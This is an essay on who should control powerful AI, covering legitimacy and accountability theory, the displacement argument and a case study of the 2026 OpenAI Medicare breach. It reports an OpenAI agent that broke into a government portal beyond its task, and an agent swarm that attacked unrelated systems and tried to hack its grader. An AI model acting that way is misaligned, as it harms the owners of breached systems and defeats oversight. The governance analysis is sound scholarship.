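# Who should control powerful AI: legitimacy, accountability and the risk that irresponsible actors get it instead

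## What makes an institution's control over AI legitimate and accountable

A few companies and the governments of the United States and China decide how the world builds and uses its most capable artificial intelligence. At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Organisations like these, which train the most capable models of their time, are known as frontier developers. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them because their parameters are published. The two governments hold legal authority over the firms on their territory.

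Most people affected by decisions about powerful AI have no vote over any of the decision-makers. Defenders of the present arrangement often reply that if responsible actors hold back from AI, less responsible ones will take their place (the displacement argument). Others want elected governments in control, public consent beforehand, wide distribution of the technology, or no such technology at all. All these camps appeal to legitimacy and accountability, but they do not always mean the same things by those words.

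### Right, belief and merit

Legitimacy is an institution's right to make rules and decisions that bind or seriously affect others. Public acceptance, which scholars often call sociological legitimacy, is the widespread belief that an institution has that right. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish the two in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). People who dispute the WTO's legitimacy, they observe, usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule rather than about what people believe, so an opinion poll could not settle the dispute. A court may keep its right to decide cases even if an unpopular ruling loses it the public's confidence, and a regime may win public confidence through propaganda without having the right to rule.

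Legitimacy is also distinct from good intentions and competence. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) contrasts it with alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Abiri's evidence is that social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak, organise and reach an audience, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that an institution has the right to control something, so this history supports the claim that good performance does not secure public acceptance. A separate but simple argument shows that good performance does not secure the right itself either. A skilled and well-meaning surgeon still may not operate on a mentally competent patient who has refused.

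Competence still matters to legitimacy, because nobody owes support to an institution that cannot do its job. It is hard to say how much competence should count and which other considerations it should be weighed against.

### A standard for institutions without an electorate

Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, the UN Security Council and the WTO. Like a frontier AI developer, these bodies affect people in nearly every country without a mandate from a world electorate, and people disagree about what they are for. But states agreed to create them, and they openly claim authority to issue rules, whereas an AI company mostly claims only to sell a service. The standard therefore applies to companies by analogy, and the analogy is closest where a company's choices work as rules, for instance about what a model will tell its users.

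Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set a standard for legitimacy that is lower than justice. People disagree too much about justice for it to serve as a shared test. Even if they agreed, progress towards justice needs working institutions, and refusing to support any imperfect institution would hinder that progress. A legitimate institution has a claim to support that does not depend on the merits of each decision. For example, a club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even a silly one. Similarly, if a frontier developer had legitimate authority over some matter, outsiders would have a reason to go along with decisions they thought mistaken, or at least not to obstruct them, which is a lot to grant a company. When someone asks what entitles the company to decide, pointing to a good decision is therefore a poor answer.

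Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of an international institution's legitimacy. Many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and a government that lacks legitimacy cannot confer it on an institution by consenting. A defender might reply that requiring universal consent protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that it would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. By this reasoning, an AI treaty between the United States and China might be legally valid and still fall short of legitimacy.

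Counting only the consent of democracies improves the test of legitimacy but leaves three problems. Staying out of the WTO would hurt a small democracy so much that its consent to join is hardly voluntary. Power passes through so many delegations between voters and international officials that the voters' influence becomes nominal. And a democratic government answers to its own citizens, not to the foreigners its decisions hurt. Buchanan and Keohane therefore keep a strong presumption that an institution without the consent of democracies is illegitimate, but they deny that this consent is enough. The exclusion of foreigners matters particularly for AI, because even a flawless democratic mandate from American voters for American AI companies would leave a user in Nairobi or Sydney without a say.

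One argument against giving the whole world democratic control over AI is that the conditions for global democracy do not exist and will not for the foreseeable future. The world's people have no political structure through which to exercise control, no habit of debating common questions as a single public, and no agreement that a world government would be good. A federation of existing states would inherit the defects of its undemocratic members. A democracy worth having also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials, which a global vote would not create.

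In place of these tests, they propose three conditions. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. Comparative benefit means that the institution does at least as well as the feasible alternatives, though an alternative counts against it only if it would bring significantly greater benefits, could be adopted without too much expense or disruption, and itself meets the first condition. Institutional integrity fails when an institution's performance departs egregiously from its own stated procedures or goals. Their example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under controls in the 1990s to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN bodies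 in charge did not follow their own accountability procedures.

None of the three conditions is strictly required. Buchanan and Keohane call them "counting principles", a term borrowed from John Rawls, because an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. They allow that an institution might fail one or two and remain legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if there were reason to believe it had the means and the will to correct the failure. The displacement argument relies on this exception, since the people who make it say that the alternative to them is worse. The exception is narrow, because whether the alternative is really that bad is a question of fact, and someone other than the institution has to be able to tell whether it has the will to correct its failures.

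Usually outsiders cannot tell, because insiders know far more about what an institution does. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add a demand about information. An institution has to give public reasons for its more consequential policies and let outsiders obtain what they need to check them. Persistent refusal creates a presumption of illegitimacy by itself, much as a buyer may think the worst of a used car when the seller will not let a mechanic look at it. The checkers must be people whose interests do not lie too close to the institution's own. (An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside reviewer with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company, would have to pass that test too.)

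Their last and strictest demand is that outsiders be able to contest what the institution is for and to whom it answers. The World Bank, they note, has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries, and more accountability of that kind may only entrench the problem. So the standards for judging the institution, the choice of who judges it, and the interests those judges represent must all be open to revision. At a frontier AI developer, outsiders would need to be able to check whether the company followed its own safety rules in training its next model. They would also need some way to ask whether it should train the model at all, and to get a reasoned answer.

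Because the standard is so flexible, it seldom yields a verdict. Buchanan and Keohane put no weights on their conditions, so a critic and an admirer of the same company could each apply them faithfully and reach opposite conclusions. But the standard is good for locating the disagreement. Two people who differ over Anthropic or OpenAI may find that they agree about rights and integrity and disagree only about what would happen if the company stopped.

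### Seven elements of accountability

Accountability is a narrower idea than legitimacy and a good deal easier to check. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, complained that the word had become a container for every sort of good intention, and cut it down to a particular relationship. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the body to which it answers, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator, a board or an electorate. He breaks the relationship into seven elements:

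1. An actor and a forum stand in a relationship.
2. The actor has an obligation to the forum.
3. What it owes is explanation and justification.
4. The subject is the actor's own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Scholars had disagreed over whether accountability requires consequences, some holding that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens argues that it does, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not actually occur. They can include a fine, a minister's resignation, a ruined reputation or the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and parliament can act on it.

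Neither transparency nor consultation passes this test, though people often take them for accountability. When an AI developer publishes a safety report, it gives a forum information to work with, but nobody in particular has to read the report, and the developer has no duty to answer anyone who does. Consultation gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A developer can survey thousands of people about their values without giving any of them the power to demand an explanation later.

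In practice, a developer's directors can question, judge and dismiss its managers, so all seven elements of accountability are present. But this makes the developer accountable to people other than those who bear the risk. Buchanan and Keohane make the same complaint about the World Bank.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, from the 1990s, gives one reason to object to a company that has no outside check on it, even if it behaves well. Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices that the other is in a position to make, whether or not it does interfere. One of Pettit's examples is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave would be free if freedom were only the absence of interference, yet he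 still needs his master's permission to live as he does, and will probably adjust his behaviour to keep the master's favour. A kinder master would not end this domination, but it could be ended by "antipower", Pettit's word for a reciprocal power that the weaker party holds over the stronger.

Hamilton applies the idea to the companies behind advertising and social-media algorithms. He adds that these firms work across borders and change their products quickly, so even strong states struggle to hold them to account. Both points apply to frontier AI developers with little change.

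Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject this approach and defend the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. They could reply that a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. Whether or not that reply works in the slave's case, it depends on confidence about how the holder of the power will behave later. Such confidence is hard to have in an AI company, because its board, owners and chief executive change, and so do the capabilities of the systems they control.

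Private companies face a further difficulty, which Abiri stresses, because no political community authorized them to control AI. Frontier developers write the rules, sometimes called a "constitution", that shape what their models will and will not say to people all over the world. Some firms have responded to similar complaints by copying public institutions. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews decisions about content and gives written reasons. Abiri grants that such procedures make decisions less arbitrary. But a fair appeal can justify how Meta moderates speech without explaining why Meta should hold that power.

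Abiri measures legitimacy by what people believe, so the objection, taken strictly, only predicts that the public will go on distrusting corporate authority. Concluding that the companies have no right to that authority requires a further premise, either that authorisation matters in itself or Pettit's claim that unchecked power wrongs the people under it. Buchanan and Keohane also make it hard to insist on a single authorising community, because a service used worldwide doesn't have one. Abiri's remedies are milder than the objection: binding public law over the companies' rulebooks, rule-making shared by states and companies, and channels through which the people affected can challenge the rules. These remedies leave open whose public law should apply when a company tests a model in one country and it causes harm in another.

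### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The company had set it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Australian time and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had the incident on record by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The Prime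 Minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI's email came 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's information as non-sensitive. That makes it a convenient case for applying Bovens's list, because almost the only interesting question is who had to answer to whom.

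When the agent gained access, no forum was responsible for monitoring systems like it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. Police, courts and parliament had their general powers. But the government taskforce and joint parliamentary committee that ended up dealing with OpenAI over the breach could take it up only after the company had disclosed it, so the relationship between actor and forum began late.

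OpenAI and Anthropic had no obligation to notify authorities, and most of the other failures follow from that. Both companies acknowledged to parliament on 6 October that the decision was at their own discretion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that on learning of the breach the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply". Buchanan and Keohane's analysis of accountability begins with standards that the actor is expected to meet, but OpenAI was drafting its standard in the weeks when it needed one to follow.

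Bovens does count informal obligations, and by late September OpenAI was under heavy political pressure to explain itself, but it still had some choice about when to do so and who would speak for it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was going to attend an Australian Senate committee hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Both sent executives to a hearing in Sydney five days later.

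Explanation and justification also came late. The email of 10 September described a security vulnerability and offered a briefing, which was useful to the agency but gave no justification. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, together with six reports. Tom's Hardware noted that the Australian case did not appear to be among them, and that the framework has a slower track for incidents affecting third parties, which would explain why. OpenAI published this information on its own timetable and addressed it to nobody in particular, which is the kind of transparency Bovens warns about.

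Nearly sixteen weeks after the breach, Kwon apologised in testimony to the committee and said OpenAI had delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. In remarks quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

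The delay he was explaining was plainly OpenAI's conduct. The break-in is less straightforward, since the company's position was that its models had taken actions it did not intend. An AI agent cannot appear before a committee, so an account of the intrusion has to explain the company's choices to run the agent without the usual safeguards and to let it reach live government websites. The government has since moved towards that view. A review it commissioned suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, under which the issue would be whether the developer of a harmful model had taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. Until such an offence becomes law, this element is only partly in place, because a company can describe the most serious part of the incident as something that happened to it.

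The committee did use its power to ask questions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. His absence spared the company some attention, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A bigger weakness was that the committee depended on OpenAI for the facts. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. By then, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its own models search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, a search that no parliamentary committee could repeat. Buchanan and Keohane hope that scattered outsiders, each with some of the evidence, will keep an institution honest because it can never be sure what they might put together. This is a weak check when nearly all the evidence is in one company's logs.

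Judgement was the element that worked best. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct effects as minor, and that his government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The government had not released the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so the public could read its conclusions but not most of the reasoning behind them.

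The evidence on consequences is thinner. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a weak source because it is a news digest compiled partly by machine, states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. It also states that federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Of these two reasons for the lack of consequences, only the first would show a gap in the law. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

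OpenAI certainly faced embarrassment in Australia, where an August survey had found that 44 per cent of people saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity, but a company of its size can withstand a good deal of embarrassment. The government also had some leverage, if it chose to use it, because OpenAI was waiting for clearance of a large Australian data centre from which it had agreed to buy computing power. Consequences were therefore possible, so under Bovens's generous wording this element of accountability was weakly present.

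Pettit's idea of domination helps to identify the power that OpenAI held from August until 10 September, which the seven elements leave blurred. OpenAI could tell Australia about the hole in the portal or keep the knowledge to itself, and no reporting rule penalised silence. Meanwhile, Services Australia could not choose to close a hole it did not know about. This power is a better candidate for domination than the break-in itself, because Pettit does not count accidental interference. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to use the power badly, but on Pettit's account that makes no difference.

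The government plans to supply most of what was missing. It announced on 10 November that it would require AI companies to report incidents and would create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. Legislation is to follow in 2027. Kwon had already told parliament that OpenAI would welcome such a law. "The representatives of society need to make more decisions," he said, so that OpenAI was not making them all.

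The Australian government also had to explain its own conduct, including why staff checked the inbox once a day and why word took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The process for holding it to account worked. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and on 23 November the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Much of the public timeline of the breach, including OpenAI's side, comes from those papers.

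## The case that responsible actors must build AI and its controls first

Nobody authorised OpenAI or Anthropic to build powerful AI, and their defenders seldom claim that anyone did. They argue instead that if careful developers stood aside, less careful ones would build it. The modest version of this displacement argument is that careful developers should make safety practical enough for everyone to use, and the strong version is that they should build the most capable models themselves. A person can accept the modest version and still think that Anthropic should never have been founded.

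Both versions assume that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any single careful actor does, and that the danger depends on how they build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon, for instance, depends on which safeguards its developer installs and how well it tests them. If both premises hold, a careful actor who declines to build AI leaves those choices to someone else.

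### Making safety cheap

The modest version adds the premise that many competing developers will take a precaution only if it puts them at little disadvantage. A developer that trains its models more carefully may end up with a weaker product, higher expenses or a later release. Researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a worst case in which making a system safe would destroy all of its performance, so developers would have to choose between an unsafe system and none. According to the entry, the real tax will probably be lower than that, though not zero.

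Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, says companies and governments can accept the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce the tax by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. The modest version relies mostly on reducing the tax, because accepting it works only if every serious competitor does the same. Suppose a safeguard adds 30 per cent to the cost of running a model. If only one company adopts it, that company will lose customers to the others, and the safeguard will protect a shrinking share of users. If researchers cut the added cost to 2 per cent, even a fairly indifferent company might adopt the safeguard to avoid bad publicity.

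In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its merits. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. His example from AI is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The filters took a good deal of effort to get working, and then more to make cheap. Karnofsky acknowledges that he is not neutral. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company.

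Training from human feedback has also spread across the industry, but Karnofsky acknowledges a dispute about what that proves. Some critics say it was a commercial innovation that spread because it made models more useful. If they are right, it would probably have spread without help from safety-minded people. The modest version is therefore most persuasive for measures that are expensive to invent and cheap to use, since a profit-seeking company has little reason to invent them or to refuse them once they exist. Some of that work doesn't require a frontier company, and Karnofsky thinks outside organisations can do just as much good.

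### Building the most capable models

The strong version says that careful people must also build frontier AI themselves. It needs three further premises:

1. A developer near the frontier can reduce risk in ways that others cannot.
2. It can stay near the frontier without becoming as careless as its rivals.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

One reason for the first premise is that safety research needs frontier models. The models of 2023 had little ability to deceive or to carry out cyberattacks, and Amodei compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever a person can) notes that this need justifies building such models only if still bigger ones are coming soon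 for some other reason. Otherwise, researchers would be creating the hazard they wanted to study.

Another reason is influence over rivals, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Karnofsky adds that a frontier company can show the public how its models behave in use, try out policies that regulators might later require, and be heard by politicians who want to know how a rule would affect the economy. He has also compared the situation to a race through a minefield, in which careful actors may need their own powerful AI to contain the damage careless ones do.

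Karnofsky used to doubt the second premise because he thought Anthropic might have to choose between being irrelevant and behaving like everybody else. By 2025 he believed it was staying relevant while behaving differently, largely because talented people wanted to work at a company that took safety seriously, and their talent made up for the extra effort safety required. He also said that competition might still eliminate that leeway.

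Karnofsky disagrees with his critics most sharply over the third premise. They often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but dares not do so alone. He agrees that racing would be wrong in that situation, in the way that littering is wrong. But he thinks too many developers simply want to race and would welcome Anthropic's departure. He expects that if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, progress would slow slightly and the world would be worse off overall. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that things might have been different around 2019, when a handful of developers had leaders who were all fairly anxious about AI. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a mass withdrawal ten years earlier would have caused a longer, though still moderate, delay, but that nobody would have made much use of it.

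OpenAI made a similar case before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 charter, it said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capability because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. The promise follows from the argument, since anyone who only wants a careful developer to win should not mind which one does. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, dismisses the promise as mostly unrealistic in *Principles for the AGI Race*.

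### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the strong version requires. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if one of the existing developers wins the race and 10 per cent if a more careful entrant wins, and the entrant has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Its entry then lowers the total risk from 20 per cent to 17 per cent (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10), so long as it changes nothing else.

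It will probably change something else, because another well-funded competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Entry is worthwhile only if the extra racing adds less than 3 points. In general, the entrant reduces risk if

*p* × (*r* − *e*) > *a*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *r* is the risk posed by the developers it would displace, *e* is the risk it poses itself, and *a* is the risk added by faster racing. The entrant's care makes a difference only in the three cases out of ten in which it wins, whereas the extra haste affects all ten.

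The gain depends on whom the entrant displaces and how safe it actually is. If half of its wins come at the expense of developers who were just as careful, those wins don't reduce the risk, and the gain falls from 3 points to 1.5. The gain also falls to 1.5 points if the entrant overrates its own safety and actually poses a risk of 15 per cent.

| Invented case | Risk without entry | Risk with entry | Change |
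|---|---|---|---|
| Entry changes nothing else | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| Half of those displaced were equally careful | 18.5% | 17% | −1.5 points |
| The entrant's own risk is really 15% | 20% | 18.5% | −1.5 points |
| Racing raises every developer's risk by a fifth | 20% | 20.4% | +0.4 points |
| The entrant's example cuts its rivals' risk to 18% | 20% | 15.6% | −4.4 points |

The last row is the Race to the Top, and it shows why Amodei puts so much weight on influence. He says his strategy is not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But in the example, anyone who could cut the rivals' risk to 18 per cent from outside the industry would achieve a 2-point reduction without adding a competitor. So a defender of entry has to show both that the influence is real and that outsiders could not have had most of it.

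Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, and the people most likely to estimate them are the ones deciding whether to enter. Saunders suggests a margin for error. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a risk to the rest of the world, but benefits ten times as large perhaps could, if independent people had reviewed the calculation. By the tenfold standard, an entrant offering a 3-point reduction could add no more than 0.3 points through racing.

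### The case in September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, kept the displacement argument but called for slower development. He still held that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast is reckless. Two things had persuaded him that careful building was no longer enough. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of creating its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

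He therefore proposed pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capability grows so that safety work can keep up. It has three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among democratic countries and their companies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time, but that researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

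Amodei's argument has always concerned two kinds of rival, and limiting the pace of AI development would affect them differently. He worries that a rival American company might be careless, and a limit that applied to every company would deal with much of that problem. His concern about an authoritarian state is what it might do with a powerful AI that worked exactly as intended, so the danger remains even if the state is careful, and it grows if the state ignores the limit. The accident risk in the calculation above does not include this danger. Somebody worried about it could support building AI even if the entrant's own models were no safer than anyone else's.

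He would therefore slow down only in ways that keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible in principle, since a country with a longer lead has more time to spend on safety before anyone overtakes it, but the measures that lengthen the lead could also make Beijing less willing to accept any agreement.

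The premise that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous needs more support than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

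In the November sequel, Amodei acknowledged that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He believed that Anthropic's record justified the strategy overall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. He also pointed to Amodei's concession that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, from second place. If a company can improve its rivals' practices from just behind the leader, taking the lead is justified only if the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration.

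### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if the calculation favours entry, many people distrust the reasoning because it resembles a familiar excuse. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of a paper first published in 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover observes that if this is a good defence, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer. Yet people who judge actions by their consequences struggle to explain what is wrong with this defence.

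Glover rejects the usual retort, "What if everyone acted like that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. It sounds terrible for every scientist to work on chemical weapons. But if a scientist's refusal would only pass the job to someone equally qualified, the result would be the same whether everyone in that position accepted or refused. Applying the test without such details may be disastrous. A state that disarms alone because it would be good if all states disarmed may be destroyed. Anthropic's defenders make a similar argument about stopping AI development alone.

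Glover finds an answer based on side effects more promising. If the scientist accepts the job, he loses time he could have spent on something useful. He also makes the work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he loses the standing to campaign against it. Doing a job he despises may damage his self-respect, and with it his capacity to behave well elsewhere. Refusing on principle would slightly improve the moral climate of science. Glover concedes that these effects will not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do little harm by accepting, but the same choice by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal.

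Frontier developers are much closer to Russell's position. There are only a few of them, and investors, governments and rivals watch what they do, so they can hardly defend themselves by saying "it makes no difference". Glover also describes spirals, in which each act makes others like it more likely, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling it. A new AI company could start one spiral by attracting money and competitors, and another, which Amodei is counting on, by making a safety practice fashionable.

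In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) treats the excuse more sympathetically. He considers a graduate who takes a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company to give most of her salary to charity. If she declined, someone else would do the job and emit at least as much carbon dioxide, so her decision leaves nobody worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Few people think Schindler should have refused to run the factories.

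But the company will have the same number of engineers whether or not she applies, whereas the founders of a new AI company add a competitor. MacAskill's reasoning therefore fits an ordinary employee of a frontier developer fairly well and its founders much less well. Even for employees the fit is imperfect, because Karnofsky estimates that progress would slow slightly if the worried people left, which implies that other people would not completely replace them.

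Another objection is that a responsible developer would itself be exposing the public to a risk of disaster. The wrongdoing of reckless developers may not give it the right to do so, even if its entry would lower the total risk. Similarly, if three gangs are planning to rob a bank, a fourth doesn't gain the right to rob it by promising to treat the staff more gently. The philosopher Bernard Williams held a related view, that a chemist called George has a strong ethical reason to refuse a job working on chemical weapons even though his replacement would do it with more zeal.

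One reply, adapted from MacAskill, is that a careful company's entry can be in the interest of every person at risk. A disaster that killed everyone would threaten everyone equally, so reducing its probability from 20 to 17 per cent would be good for each person, and a well-informed public would ask the company to enter. The fourth gang offers its victims nothing comparable unless it stops one of the others. I find this reply strong where it applies, but it depends on the numbers being right and covers only harms that everybody shares. Workers who lose their jobs to AI, for example, still lose them if the company that automated the work was careful. The public also has not been asked, and its hypothetical consent is not equivalent to actual consent.

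Another reply is that moral rules have exceptions in emergencies. In Williams's other case, a captain will kill twenty captives unless Jim, a traveller, shoots one of them, and even Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. But Jim knows what the captain will do and his choice won't lead other captains to take prisoners, whereas a developer has to guess what its rivals will do and may be influencing them.

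Saunders would keep a strict rule because people who race to build a dangerous technology tend to be wrong about the world and biased about themselves. He asks which principles would be good for anyone in their position to adopt. "Race if you believe you are the careful one" is a bad principle because that belief is easy to hold. OpenAI's founders reasoned in roughly this way, and some of their colleagues later left to found Anthropic on similar reasoning. Glover's doubts about imaginary universal behaviour do not apply here, because several developers really are following this principle.

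The Manhattan Project shows how people can keep acting on such reasoning after its premise is no longer true. Many scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once it became clear that Hitler would not, but the project went on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. Saunders concludes that anyone in a race needs up-to-date evidence about the other side, a serious attempt at alternatives such as negotiation, and written conditions for stopping.

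*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* likewise calls on AI companies to name verifiable observations that would lead them to consider stopping. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, but that condition depends on the company's own beliefs. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, would stop if a model capable of unlimited harm showed concrete signs of malice. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause would move governments and rivals or merely amuse them. That question is sensible, but outsiders can't use it to tell when the argument for continuing has failed.

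### What a sound argument would establish

If the strong version is sound and the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it, that would largely establish comparative benefit under Buchanan and Keohane's standard. It would not fully establish it, because the argument usually compares the careful company with a careless one. Other feasible alternatives might include the same company under binding regulation, a public laboratory, or an agreed slowdown, and the comparison with a reckless rival does not show that the company is better than those.

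The displacement argument does not show that a developer meets the other conditions of legitimacy. It supports two equally careful developers to the same degree, even if one lets outsiders check whether it follows its own safety rules and the other refuses. It also doesn't establish whether either developer respects basic rights, or whether the people affected can contest its aims. And a reason for a company to build a system does not by itself justify letting the company decide who may use the system, what values it should have, or how soon its successor should arrive.

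Karpf (2026) presses the last of these points in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's being sincere would not settle that question. Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how people use AI, and by November he was outlining legislation that would bind his own company.

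The Manhattan Project also shows that people who help build a technology to keep it in good hands can lose control over how it is used. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had urged the American government to take up the bomb, later petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using it, but the petition never reached him. A careful builder reduces risk only while it keeps control of what it has built. The displacement argument applies to governments as well as companies, so a government that thinks itself more responsible than Anthropic can use it to justify taking over.

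## The case for control by elected governments, alone or jointly

An elected government can claim authority over AI without proving that it would be more careful than Anthropic. Voters can remove the people who run it, courts can overrule them, and the laws that give them power also limit it. Most of Bovens's elements of accountability are therefore in place before anything goes wrong. Senator Payman could get the Medicare correspondence from the Australian government by asking for it, while parliament had to rely on OpenAI's account of what was in its logs.

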